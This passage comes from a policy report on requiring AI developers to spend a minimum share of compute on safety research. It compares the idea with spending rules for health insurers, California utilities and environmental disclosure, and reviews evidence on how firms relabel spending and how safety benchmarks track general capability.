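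For a developer with 100 units of compute, the two stages look like this beside a rough estimate for Anthropic. The Anthropic row combines the July safety share with Tom's Hardware's estimate of how the company's compute costs divide:

| | Serving customers | Safety research | Capability research and other internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in 2026, roughly | 34 | 4 | 62 |
| Start, with both minimums in force | 70 | 5 | 25 |
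| Full minimum | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Raising the safety minimum from 5 to 25 units would take the extra 20 units from capability research, not customer service. Safety's share of R&D compute, meaning everything except customer service, would rise from 5 of 30 units (about 17 per cent) to 25 of 30 (83 per cent). The 25 per cent minimum applies to all compute, so it is much more demanding than the call for one-third of R&D compute, which would require only 10 units.

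The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 safety units would still advance capabilities as much as 5 units of capability research would, bringing the total effect on capabilities to that of 10 units of dedicated research. Gan's assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute helps explain why the group wants to start with a low minimum. If companies in effect diverted all the safety compute to capabilities at the start, they would have 30 units for capability research instead of 25, and it would go about 10 per cent faster. The same abuse at the full minimum would give them 30 units instead of 5 and make capability research almost two and a half times as fast.

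The customer minimum needs its own rules because a developer could use outside customers to help train its next model. A friendly company might buy computing services, use them to generate training data and send the data back. The group therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. It suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the split if penalties were harsh, but it prefers auditors who work inside the companies with extensive access.

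Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit safety groups, which have less reason to use it for a commercial model. However, at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, 25 per cent would be about $2.5 billion a quarter, while the AI Safety Fund began with pledges of over $10 million in total. Outside groups would need years to grow enough to use a large part of such a donation well.

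### The cost of publication

The group itself worries most that too much publication would make the research less useful. A company that had to publish all its code would keep its best production code and algorithms out of the experiments to hide them from rivals. Its safety researchers might then study an older or simplified system and learn little about the models the company uses.

The exceptions for sensitive code reduce this problem but require some of the judgment that publication was meant to avoid. When a developer asks to withhold a training method, an auditor has to decide whether it is a safety detail or a capability advance that competitors should see. Some safety work is also dangerous to publish in full. For example, a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may produce the instructions that the test was meant to keep from people who would misuse them.

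Another weakness is that the proposal sets no deadline for publication, so a company that discovered a better training method on its safety compute could use it for six months before anyone else read about it. A short deadline would fix much of this, though the company's researchers would still understand the method better than people who had only read the paper. Foreign developers would also read the paper. The group accepts that publishing research is less attractive when only the United States does it, which is partly why its domestic plan covers safety research rather than all AI research.

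The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative, an internal minimum with no duty to publish. Third-party auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research. They would also estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its best models, and the government would adjust the minimum based on those gains. Researchers could work with production code, which would make their results more relevant. But auditors would have to separate safety work from capability work after all, and they would also have to estimate the value of insights the company has not yet used, which is harder.

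The audited version looks easier to start with, because Anthropic already sorts its compute by purpose and plans to let embedded evaluators monitor the result. The advantage of publication is that thousands of outside researchers could notice a fake safety project, including one that an auditor had missed or been persuaded by a company to accept.

### Arbitrary percentages and different needs

Nobody has shown that safety work needs a third, a quarter or a twentieth of a company's resources. Critics can fairly say that a legislature would be choosing an arbitrary number, and that companies might then treat the minimum as a maximum. Supporters can answer that AI law already uses chosen thresholds, such as 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and that a legislature can revise them. This answer is stronger for a low minimum than for a high one. A mistaken minimum of 5 per cent would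 cost a company little, and the AI Futures Project gives a reason for that level. It gives no comparable reason for choosing 25 per cent over 20 or 30, and would rely on adjusting the figure as evidence came in.

A high minimum could also waste resources. If safety research often depends more on expertise than on chips, as Anthropic says, a team that suddenly received six times as much compute might run large experiments of little value just to use it up. Under Gan's square-root assumption, about six times the compute would make research only two and a half times as fast. The AI Futures Project replies that some safety research needs a lot of compute, as does monitoring models while they run. AI agents may also ease the shortage of people, because they turn compute into research labour. A phased increase would show whether teams could use the extra compute before the law required much more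 of it.

Because companies differ, the EU bases what counts as adequate resources on each model's risks. A uniform percentage doesn't allow for these differences, but it keeps a company that invests in safety from falling behind a rival that refuses to. It is also harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a compute minimum applies equally to all.

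Even so, the group would prefer a well-run system of risk limits to fixed percentages. It argues that a constant compute share provides most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, but that time would be more useful later, when the dangers are greater and AI can help with safety research. A risk limit would also give a company reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a safer design, neither of which counts towards a compute share. But the group concedes that a limit on near-term risk may do too little for long-term safety research, which a minimum share supports directly.

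IFP would not set a standing percentage, because its incentives would apply only past a risk threshold. It warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth, and it asks whether the government should try at all to influence where the freed resources go. Waiting for a threshold would spare companies spending that may prove unnecessary, but it relies on someone recognising the threshold in time. A company that had not built up a safety staff by then could not quickly make good use of a large share of its compute for safety work.

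The AI Futures Project wants a trial with a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 per cent, so that companies and auditors can work out the publication rules before they matter more. It also suggests a more modest trial in which the government would set up verification of compute shares without enforcing a minimum. This would amount to audited spending disclosure and give legislators a measured baseline for choosing a percentage.

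## Spending reports in health insurance, utilities and environmental law

Governments in the United States already make companies in other industries report what they spend on a public purpose. Health insurers must also spend a minimum percentage on that purpose, so their rule is the closest existing equivalent to the proposed minimum safety share. California's gas and electricity utilities must explain large gaps between the safety spending their regulator approved and what they spent. Securities law requires companies to disclose some environmental spending to investors, and for two decades the government also ran a confidential survey of factories' environmental spending.

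### Health insurers and the medical loss ratio

The medical loss ratio is roughly the share of premiums that a health insurer spends on medical care rather than keeping for administration and profit. Congress set a national minimum for it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, in a section entitled "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage". Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, count 29 states that already had minimums, with a median of only 65 per cent. State officials generally checked insurers' forecasts when approving premiums but did not enforce the minimum against actual spending.

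The federal minimum took effect in 2011. It is 80 per cent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 per cent for policies sold to large employers. Leaving aside some adjustments for small insurers and for payments between insurers, the formula in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* is:

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

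Claims are what the insurer pays for care. Quality improvement covers activities such as preventing medical errors and repeat hospital stays. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires insurers to calculate the ratio separately for each state and market. The calculation generally covers three years, so one unusually healthy year has less effect.

An insurer that falls below the minimum must refund the difference to its customers. Suppose that an insurer collects $104 million a year from individual customers and has $100 million left after taxes and fees. If it spends $76 million on claims and $1 million on quality improvement, its ratio is 77 per cent. That is 3 percentage points below the 80 per cent minimum, so it owes its customers $3 million. If it could count $2 million of office costs as quality improvement, its ratio would rise to 79 per cent and the rebate would fall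 by the same $2 million, to $1 million.

Insurers send annual reports to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule and audits some of the reports. Researchers can use the CMS database, which includes each insurer's premiums, claims, administrative costs and rebates by state. Customers mostly notice the rule when they receive a rebate.

### What counts as quality improvement

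CMS tightened the definitions in 2022 because its audits had found insurers inflating their ratios. The final rule in the Federal Register (2022) describes two methods.

Some insurers paid "bonuses" to hospitals or groups of doctors whenever the insurer's ratio fell below a set level. The insurer in the example could pay a $3 million bonus to a hospital with the same owner. If the bonus counted as a claim, the ratio would reach 80 per cent, the insurer would owe no rebate and the money would stay within the corporate group. In some cases the bonus went to the parent company and not to anyone who treated patients. A bonus now counts only if the insurer ties it to clearly defined, measurable and documented standards of clinical care or quality.

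Other insurers counted overheads such as marketing, lobbying and outside contractors' profits as quality improvement. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) limits quality spending to direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who do the work. The excluded costs listed in the Federal Register include company retreats and wall art. If an employee spends 40 per cent of the week on quality improvement, the insurer may count 40 per cent of that person's salary and benefits, and must keep records to support the figure. It may not count any of the cost of the employee's general office software, because the insurer would have needed that anyway.

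Insurers argued that excluding a contractor's profit would discourage them from hiring specialists. CMS replied that an insurer that did the work itself could not count its own profit either, so the same rule should apply to a contractor doing the insurer's job.

Some insurers would prefer not to itemise their spending on quality improvement. From 2017, insurers could instead claim a flat 0.8 per cent of premiums without showing what they had spent. A federal court struck down this option in 2021, and CMS declined a request to restore it. A flat allowance saves much record-keeping, but it gives the same credit to an insurer with a large quality programme and one with none.

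Even with these limits, CMS has trouble finding improper bonuses, because insurers report only a total for each state and market and do not describe the bonus schemes behind it. CMS has also found a percentage alone insufficient in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Private Medicare plans had been reporting only their percentage and any money they owed, and CMS (2022) explains that it was restoring the fuller reports it had required for 2014–2017. According to Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA*, CMS has since extended the ban on counting overheads to managed care plans in Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes.

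### Whether the minimum worked

Insurers paid more than $1 billion in rebates for 2011 and nearly $2.8 billion in total by the end of 2015. In the individual market, the share of customers whose insurer had a ratio below 80 per cent fell from 52 per cent in 2010 to 30 per cent in 2013. CMS has cited the rebates and higher ratios as evidence of success.

An insurer can raise its ratio by charging less or by paying out more, and Congress wanted insurers to charge less. Cicala and colleagues explain why insurers might prefer to pay out more. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims, for example, owes a $1 rebate. If its staff persuade a hospital to accept $1 less, claims fall to $78 and the rebate rises to $2, so the insurer has paid for the negotiation and gained nothing from it.

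To test this, they used annual accounts from 2005 to 2013 that insurers filed in a standard format with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Their main sample covered 184 insurers in the individual market, counting each state separately. They sorted the insurers by their average ratio in 2006–2010 and compared those below the new minimum with those already above it or exempt from it. If the gap between the two groups changed abruptly in 2011, after allowing for earlier trends, the rule was the likely cause.

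| Insurers below the minimum, individual market | Estimated change, compared with the other insurers |
|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio | Up 7.3 percentage points, close to their average shortfall of about 8 points |
| Claims per person, average for 2011–2013 | Up about 7 per cent |
| Claims per person, 2011 alone | Up about 5 per cent |
| Claims per person, 2013 alone | Up about 11 per cent |
| Premiums per person | Down about 2.5 per cent, too uncertain to distinguish from no change |

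In a second version of the analysis, which accounted for how far below the minimum each insurer had been, premiums fell at first but the effect faded. In the market for employers' policies, claims rose by about 2 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise.

The insurers did not raise the ratio mainly by relabelling administrative costs. Quality improvement was only about 1 per cent of premiums, so even a large increase in it would have changed the ratio very little, and administrative costs fell by much less than claims rose. A sudden influx of sick customers is also unlikely to explain the rise in claims. Even if the affected insurers had gained 20 per cent more customers, near the top of the plausible range, the new customers would have had to be 42 per cent sicker than the old ones to account for it.

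Cicala and colleagues think the insurers offered more generous coverage, bargained less hard with hospitals, or both. The two would affect patients very differently, but the researchers could not tell them apart in the data. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket.

The evidence is limited because insurers with low ratios differed from the others before the rule, and other parts of the Affordable Care Act also took effect around 2011. The comparison also can't detect an effect that the rule had on every insurer equally. But the result held under many changes to the method, including leaving out non-profit insurers, so it is good evidence that companies can meet a minimum honestly and still defeat its purpose.

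### California's utilities after San Bruno

In September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people, put 51 in hospital and destroyed 38 homes. A state Senate analysis, quoted by the Public Advocates Office (2024), found that utilities had at times diverted safety money to other purposes or left it unspent, and that this may have contributed to the explosion and other accidents. The Public Advocates Office represents customers before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the utilities.

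The Commission decides every few years how much a utility may collect from customers, based partly on spending forecasts for hundreds of programmes. The utility does not have to match those forecasts, because managers need some freedom to respond to storms and new hazards. As a result, customers may pay for safety work that never happens.

The reporting duty grew in stages. CPUC's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports* dates PG&E's first spending reports to 2011. A later CPUC letter describes a 2014 decision that required utilities to compare each year's approved and actual spending on reducing risk, and a 2019 decision that set detailed requirements. In 2017, the Legislature passed SB 549, which requires utilities to tell the CPUC when they redirect money approved for maintenance, safety or reliability.

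For each programme, a utility reports the approved cost, the actual cost and, where possible, the amount of work planned and done. It must explain any difference between approved and actual capital spending (on long-lasting equipment) that exceeds $20 million, or that exceeds both $10 million and 20 per cent. For running costs, the dollar thresholds are half as large. The utility must also explain any difference of more than 20 per cent between the amount of work planned and done, whatever the cost.

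### One line in PG&E's report

PG&E's MAT 08J programme replaces worn overhead power lines outside the areas with the highest fire risk. According to CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), the approved cost for 2024 was $46.9 million, but PG&E spent $4.9 million. The shortfall of about $42 million was 89 per cent of the approved cost and more than twice the $20 million threshold, so PG&E had to explain it.

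PG&E first wrote that it had prioritized strengthening other lines against fire. When the Commission's staff asked for more detail, PG&E gave a different main reason, saying it had moved the money to emergency replacements, extra capacity and new poles. The staff asked how much had gone to each, but PG&E did not give the amounts. The staff concluded that without them nobody could verify whether the decision was prudent.

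The staff also asked when PG&E expected to finish the postponed work. PG&E declined to answer because the Commission had decided in 2022 not to require action plans for unfinished work. The staff replied that they wanted only an estimated date, and recommended that PG&E report that date, the amount of postponed work and the risk it created.

The Public Advocates Office considered this part of a pattern. It told the Commission that PG&E had underspent on the programme by $101 million over five years, but had overspent by about $220 million in 2024 alone on emergency replacements, which include lines that have already failed. It argued that neglecting the planned work had caused some of the emergencies. That is plausible, but storms also cause emergencies. How much each contributed can't be determined from the spending figures.

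### What the totals hide

PG&E's total spending in 2024 was $2.1 billion above the approved level. A reader who saw only the total would have had no reason to suspect that the company had nearly stopped replacing worn lines under one of its safety programmes. Three lines from the Commission's review show how much the explanations matter:

| Line in the 2024 report | Approved | Spent | Main explanation |
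|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn overhead lines | $46.9 million | $4.9 million | PG&E moved the money to more urgent work |
| Emergency preparedness | $196.5 million | $41.1 million | PG&E recorded much of this work under new accounting codes |
| Repairing corroded gas pipes | $0.3 million | $9.5 million | The jobs were harder than expected, and a new accounting rule added 12 more |
| All programmes | $13.67 billion | $15.77 billion | Spending rose on power lines, tree clearance, staff benefits and emergencies |

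The cut to the emergency budget line appears far larger than the cut to power lines partly because much of the emergency work continued under other headings. PG&E had created new codes to make its wildfire spending easier to identify. The staff asked for a table matching the old codes to the new ones, and they want PG&E to include it in every report until the next set of costs is approved.

PG&E used to treat a gas pipe repair as capital spending only if it covered more than 100 feet. It lowered the threshold to 40 feet after making the forecast, and this change accounted for 12 of the 23 jobs in the 2024 figure.

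A company can also overspend its budget while falling behind on the work, so spending figures without a count of the work done can make it look more careful than it is. In 2023, PG&E spent more than the approved amount on testing wooden poles for decay but left 55 per cent of the planned inspections undone, according to the Public Advocates Office.

### Who checks the utilities

The reports are public. Commission staff review them, ask questions and publish their conclusions, and the Public Advocates Office files comments. In PG&E's report for 2024, the staff found several tables that the company had to correct. They also found that it had explained missing data only for programmes with large spending differences, though it was required to do so for all programmes.

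An audit is needed to check that the money was spent as reported, and audits have been less regular. The accounting firm Crowe (2021) examined whether PG&E's wildfire prevention spending complied with its approved funding. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) says that the Commission does not regularly carry out such audits despite existing legal requirements. Ava, a public electricity supplier in PG&E's area, has an interest in the dispute over PG&E's rates.

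The greater weakness is that, even after the Commission learns of a shortfall, a utility can comply with the reporting rule by repeatedly explaining why it has not done the work. PG&E did none of its approved manhole inspections in 2022, said the work would continue, and then did none in 2023. The Public Advocates Office argues that no process exists to make a utility finish such work or justify dropping it. The reports did let the Office show that some of the same programmes had fallen behind year after year, which would have been hard for outsiders to establish without them.

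### Environmental spending in company filings

American companies have had to tell investors about some environmental spending since the 1970s. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environment in their work. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the SEC to require much broader disclosure from listed companies and sued the agency. The SEC adopted narrower rules, and a federal appeals court upheld its approach in 1979, so the disclosures remained centred on what matters financially to investors.

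Item 101 of the SEC's Regulation S-K currently requires a company to describe the material effects that complying with government regulations, including environmental ones, may have on its capital spending, earnings and competitive position. The description must include the company's estimated capital spending on environmental control facilities for the current year and any later period for which the amount is material.

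Under this rule, a chemical company that plans to spend $400 million on equipment to clean its waste gases may have to publish the estimate in advance. The rule covers much less than the company's total environmental spending. Electricity for the equipment and wages for the engineers who run it and the staff who monitor emissions are running costs, so the company has to report them only if their effect on earnings is material. A large company can also leave out the equipment if it decides the cost is too small to mention.

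Managers make the estimate, and SEC staff may question it when they review a filing. In 1979 the SEC brought a case against United States Steel over its disclosures about the cost of meeting environmental rules, but such cases have been uncommon. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed environmental disclosure in 2004 and could not tell how well companies complied. This was because a filing with little environmental information might come from a company that had few obligations, considered them immaterial or was breaking the rule, and no one could tell which without the company's own records.

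### The pollution abatement survey

The US government also wanted to know what environmental rules cost industry as a whole, which company filings could not show. From 1973 to 1994 the Census Bureau surveyed manufacturers about their pollution abatement costs every year except 1987. The survey asked a sample of factories for their capital spending and operating costs, with separate figures for air pollution, water pollution and solid waste.

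Factories had to answer, but by law the Census Bureau could publish only totals, for example by industry or state, and no regulator could use a factory's answers against it. Approved researchers could study individual answers under strict conditions. A factory therefore had little to gain from exaggerating or hiding its efforts, but also little reason to spend much time on the form.

Capital spending was easier to report when a factory added a separate device, such as a chimney filter, because the device had its own invoice. Operating costs were rarely invoiced separately. A worker might spend an hour of each shift on the filter, one meter might measure electricity for the whole building, and one team might maintain all the equipment. Most factories did not keep separate accounts for these costs, so someone had to estimate them.

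The problem was worse when a factory reduced pollution by changing how it made its product. Suppose a paint factory replaces a worn-out oven. An ordinary new one costs $2 million, but the factory buys a $2.6 million model that emits fewer fumes and saves $50,000 of fuel a year. The pollution cost could be the whole $2.6 million, the extra $600,000, or, if the factory would have bought the better oven for its fuel savings alone, nothing. Because of those savings, the operating cost could even be negative. To choose the right figures, the manager had to estimate what the factory would have done without environmental rules, and after twenty years of regulation nobody could know that with much confidence.

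These difficulties affected the reporting of operating costs, which made up more than three quarters of the total in the last survey. For 2005, manufacturers reported about $21 billion of operating costs and about $6 billion of capital spending.

Researchers who compared reported environmental spending with factories' total costs reached very different conclusions. Joshi, Krishnan and Lave studied 55 steel mills and estimated in 2001 that each extra dollar of visible environmental cost came with $9 to $10 more hidden in other accounts. The same year, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih found that across several industries, an extra dollar of reported environmental spending was associated with a fall of 18 cents in other production costs, though the margin of error included no change. Both results could be right, since steel may be unusual, but together they leave great doubt about how closely reported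 spending matched the true cost.

The survey lapsed mainly for lack of money. The Census Bureau stopped it after 1994 to save money. The Environmental Protection Agency paid for another round covering 1999 and a redesigned one covering 2005, but the government has not run the survey since. The questions changed between rounds, so the figures are hard to compare over time. Improving the design required interviews with factories, trial forms and guidance, which made the survey more expensive to run.

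### What carries over to AI

Insurers and utilities had three things that made their spending reports workable, and frontier developers lack all of them:

| | Regulated prices or margins | Standard accounts for the spending | Agreed list of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurers | Yes | Yes | Mostly: medical claims and defined quality activities |
| California utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes: programmes that the Commission reviews |
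| Manufacturers in the abatement survey | Generally no | No | Partly: air, water and waste |
| Frontier developers | No | No | No |

In California, regulators approve a utility's budget as part of price regulation, and its actual spending can be compared with that budget. A utility usually has reason to ask for a generous safety budget, because its customers will pay for it. An AI developer sets its own budget, and if it had to explain any spending below its plan, it would have reason to plan for less. Comparing a developer's plan with its spending could still be informative, but a developer that met its plan might have planned to spend very little.

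The insurers' rebate could carry over more easily. It equals the shortfall, so an insurer can't save money by missing the minimum and paying a small fine. A developer that spent $300 million less than the minimum on safety could have to give that sum to outside safety researchers. Paying customers would make less sense than it does in insurance, because many people at risk from an AI model have never paid for one.

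The finding on insurers' claims is a warning for anyone designing a minimum safety share, but the comparison is imperfect. Higher claims were a disappointment because Congress wanted lower premiums, whereas a minimum safety share is supposed to raise spending. The risk is that a developer would spend more without getting more safety work. If its evaluation team found a way to run $200 million of tests for $100 million, a binding minimum would require the developer to spend the other $100 million on something else that counts. It might fund new research, or it might stop looking for savings and pay a sister company more for the same chips. Counting only direct costs would not prevent inflated prices, so an auditor would also need to check what the developer paid related companies.

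Researchers could tell sooner whether an AI rule was working if developers already reported their spending in a standard way. Cicala and colleagues could measure the effect of the insurance minimum because comparable figures existed for the years before it. If a legislature introduced a minimum safety share before developers had published consistent figures, researchers would have no earlier trend to compare later spending with.

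The lack of an agreed list of tasks is the hardest gap to fill. A mile of replaced power line represents much the same work every year, whereas one AI evaluation may take an afternoon and another three months. Developers could still report planned and completed tests for each model, as California's utilities do for inspections. Comparing the number of tests between two developers would be much less meaningful than comparing one developer's completed tests with its plan.

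Frontier developers most resemble the manufacturers in the abatement survey, because they also build much of their safety work into the product. A training method that makes a model both more reliable and less dangerous raises the same question as the paint factory's oven. Anthropic avoided that question with a rule that counts evenly mixed work as capability. Under the survey's approach, its staff would have had to estimate what the company would have spent if it had no concern for safety, which they could hardly have done. A company can apply a fixed rule without making such an estimate, and an auditor can check the result.

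Item 101 already applies to listed AI developers, and its wording covers government regulations in general. If complying with the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 materially changed a developer's capital spending or earnings, the developer would have to describe the effect. It would not have to report voluntary safety research. The SEC could name AI safety in the rule, as it did environmental control facilities. If it copied that clause exactly, though, developers would report estimated spending on equipment but not the salaries of safety researchers.

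## Relabelling and other ways to distort a reported figure

A developer that has to publish a safety share can raise it without doing any more safety work. The simplest way is to relabel existing or unrelated work as safety work. It can also change the total used to calculate the share, or choose a reporting period in which the share was higher.

Take an invented developer that spends $1,000 million a year on R&D. Of that, $50 million goes to alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, so its safety share is 5 per cent. It then takes five steps, each on top of the ones before:

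| Step | Safety spending | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 million | $1,000 million | 5% |
| Rename a $20 million team that builds spam filters "platform safety" | $70 million | $1,000 million | 7% |
| Count $30 million of training that mainly makes the model more useful to customers | $100 million | $1,000 million | 10% |
| Move $20 million of the research department's rent and recruitment costs into the safety budget | $120 million | $1,000 million | 12% |
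| Treat $100 million of a training run as a product launch cost, outside R&D | $120 million | $900 million | 13.3% |
| Report only the half-year after the training run ended | $60 million | $400 million | 15% |

The last row assumes that the company spread its safety spending evenly over the year, but that only $400 million of its $900 million in other R&D spending fell in the second half. The original safety researchers still have $50 million.

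Safety is such a small part of R&D that relabelling 1 per cent of R&D as safety raises the safety budget by a fifth. To reach 15 per cent by relabelling alone, the company would have to move $100 million, a tenth of its R&D. If it only shrank the reported total, it would have to leave out two thirds of its R&D, which readers would probably notice.

Some of these steps are defensible on their own, because spam filters stop some misuse and safety researchers need offices. A company could take all five without forging any invoices.

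### Chinese firms at a tax threshold

Economists have measured relabelling in a Chinese tax programme called InnoCom. From 2008, a firm could pay 15 per cent income tax instead of the standard 25 per cent if its R&D reached a set share of its sales. The threshold was 3 per cent for large firms, 4 per cent for medium ones and 6 per cent for small ones. A large firm that raised its R&D from 2.9 to 3 per cent of sales could therefore go from no tax cut to the full one.

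*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported R&D at or just above the threshold for the tax cut, which varied with firm size. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before 2008 and did not cluster at the old threshold. They did cluster at the new one after losing those rates, which is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the clustering.

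They used a feature of Chinese accounting to separate real research from relabelled costs. Firms record R&D as an administrative expense, alongside office equipment, business travel and administrators' salaries, and the tax data listed R&D separately from the rest. If a firm relabels other administrative costs as research, those costs fall as reported R&D rises, whereas they have no obvious reason to fall if the firm simply does more research.

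Among large firms, the other administrative costs dropped at the threshold by 0.8 per cent of sales. For a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, that would be 8 million yuan, about a quarter of the 30 million yuan of R&D it needed to qualify. Small and medium firms showed similar drops at their own thresholds, and no group's costs changed abruptly at the thresholds for other sizes.

The drop alone doesn't show how much R&D was relabelled, because firms that chose to join the programme differed from those that did not. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm weighs real research, which makes it more productive, against relabelling, which risks punishment. They fitted it to data for large firms, which do most of the R&D, and estimated that on average 24.2 per cent of reported R&D was relabelled. The figure ranged from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent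 for one at the ninetieth, and firms with few promising research projects relabelled the most.

In the model, the programme also raised the median participating firm's true R&D by 16.4 per cent. Some of the drop in administrative costs may have been genuine too, if firms cut office spending to pay for research or began to record research they had previously missed. When the economists assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other estimates hardly changed.

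Like the Chinese tax cut, a minimum safety share would give developers a large incentive to reach a threshold. It would therefore probably lead to more relabelling than a duty to disclose, under which each extra percentage point would improve a developer's reputation only slightly. Chen and colleagues estimated that, with a 6 per cent threshold, increasing the reward by lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent would raise the relabelled fraction by almost 10 percentage points, though it would also increase real research. A heavier fine for missing a minimum safety share could likewise increase both safety work and relabelling.

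### Indian companies above the minimum

A threshold can also pull down spending that was already above it. India's Companies Act of 2013 tells companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 per cent of their average profit over three years on social causes such as education and health, or to explain why they have not. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found complete figures for 55 of the 100 largest companies, covering the year before the rule took effect and its first year:

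| Spending before the rule | Companies | Average share of profit | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 per cent | 45 | Rose from about 0.8% to 1.5% | Rose from 14.1 to 22.6 billion rupees |
| 2 per cent or more | 10 | Fell from about 2.7% to 2.2% | Fell from 16.4 to 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending therefore rose, but the most generous companies cut back. Ten companies are a very small sample, and the rule covered every large company, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The high spenders might also have moved back towards a normal level even without the rule. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this on companies that had spent between 1 and 2 per cent, since the typical figure was about 1 per cent. If companies had just been returning to normal, this group should have spent less, but its average rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

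They suggest that high spending may have lost its value as a signal once every company was expected to spend something. Companies could also have treated the figure in the law as a target, or their managers may have lost some of their own motivation. The data don't show which explanation is right. The pattern seems to have lasted, since Beloskar and Rao report that few Indian companies have continued to spend more than the minimum.

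Companies may also have chosen social projects that served their own interests. Dharmapala and Khanna found that companies under the rule became less likely to advertise, perhaps because social projects brought them similar goodwill. This result was weaker among smaller companies. Still, *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2021) estimates that each million rupees spent on education led to 49 more enrolled students and two more teachers.

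A developer with a safety share of 8 per cent might respond to a 5 per cent minimum by cutting its share, as the generous Indian companies did. Its reported figure would still be accurate, and a regulator that checked only for compliance would not notice the cut.

### Work that improves safety and the product

Training on human feedback is one kind of mixed work that is hard to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The comparisons can teach a model to write better emails and to refuse to help make a poison.

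Test results do not always separate the two benefits either. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure anything beyond general ability. The paper uses its title term to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is the sum of its scaled test results under those weights:

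capability score of i = w₁ × test₁ + w₂ × test₂ + … + w₁₂ × test₁₂

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order.

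| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| People or an AI judge prefer the model's answers (two benchmarks) | 62% and 79% |
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| It does not tell users what they want to hear | −67% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

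Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. More capable models did worse on the tests of flattery and weapons knowledge, so a developer could not present greater capability as safety progress on those tests.

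The choice of measure can change the result even for a single property. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One had a 20 per cent correlation with accuracy, while the other had a 95.5 per cent correlation because it also rewards a model for being right more often.

These results are about test scores rather than budgets, and the models tested were released by 2024. A high correlation shows that a benchmark can't separate safety from capability, but the research behind it may still be useful. For example, researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do often use a set of very hard science questions. Scores on those questions naturally rise with capability, which is little evidence either way about whether the supervision methods work. Westover and Sheffield still found classification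 difficult in 2026 when they tried to define capabilities work.

### Which remedies stop which distortions

| Remedy | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, with direct costs only | Renaming, product work and overheads | Useful work that falls outside the definition |
| Separate line for mixed work | Product work counted as safety | Ordinary product work placed in the mixed line |
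| Fixed total and reporting year | A shrunken total and a favourable period | Anything added to safety spending |
| Job-level records | Later renaming and a favourable period | Labels that were wrong from the start |
| Outside checks | All five, with enough access | Close judgments about purpose |
| Whistleblowers | Changes that staff can see | Changes known only to a few accountants |

A fixed total is the easiest to enforce. Chen and colleagues found no sign that Chinese firms understated their sales to raise their R&D share. The tax authority held invoices from the firms' business partners, and managers wanted high sales because these reflected well on them. An AI developer could use the R&D expense in its audited accounts as the total, and bills from cloud companies could help confirm its compute. But with a fixed total and a full year, the invented developer would still report 12 per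 cent, because seven of the ten false percentage points come from what it counts as safety.

A narrow definition would remove those seven points, but it would leave out valuable work. Ren and colleagues would define safety research as work on goals that can be measured separately from general capability. That could exclude most training on human feedback and research on supervising very capable models, even where such work prevents serious harm. Managers might then move people from useful mixed projects to less useful ones that count as safety research. The definition would also need regular revision, because a problem that is separate from capability today may disappear as models improve.

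The definition should apply to tasks rather than teams. Ren and colleagues observe that people often treat research as safety work simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. Warnings about how to use a test are not enough either. One test of bias includes a set of unambiguous questions as a comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety measure.

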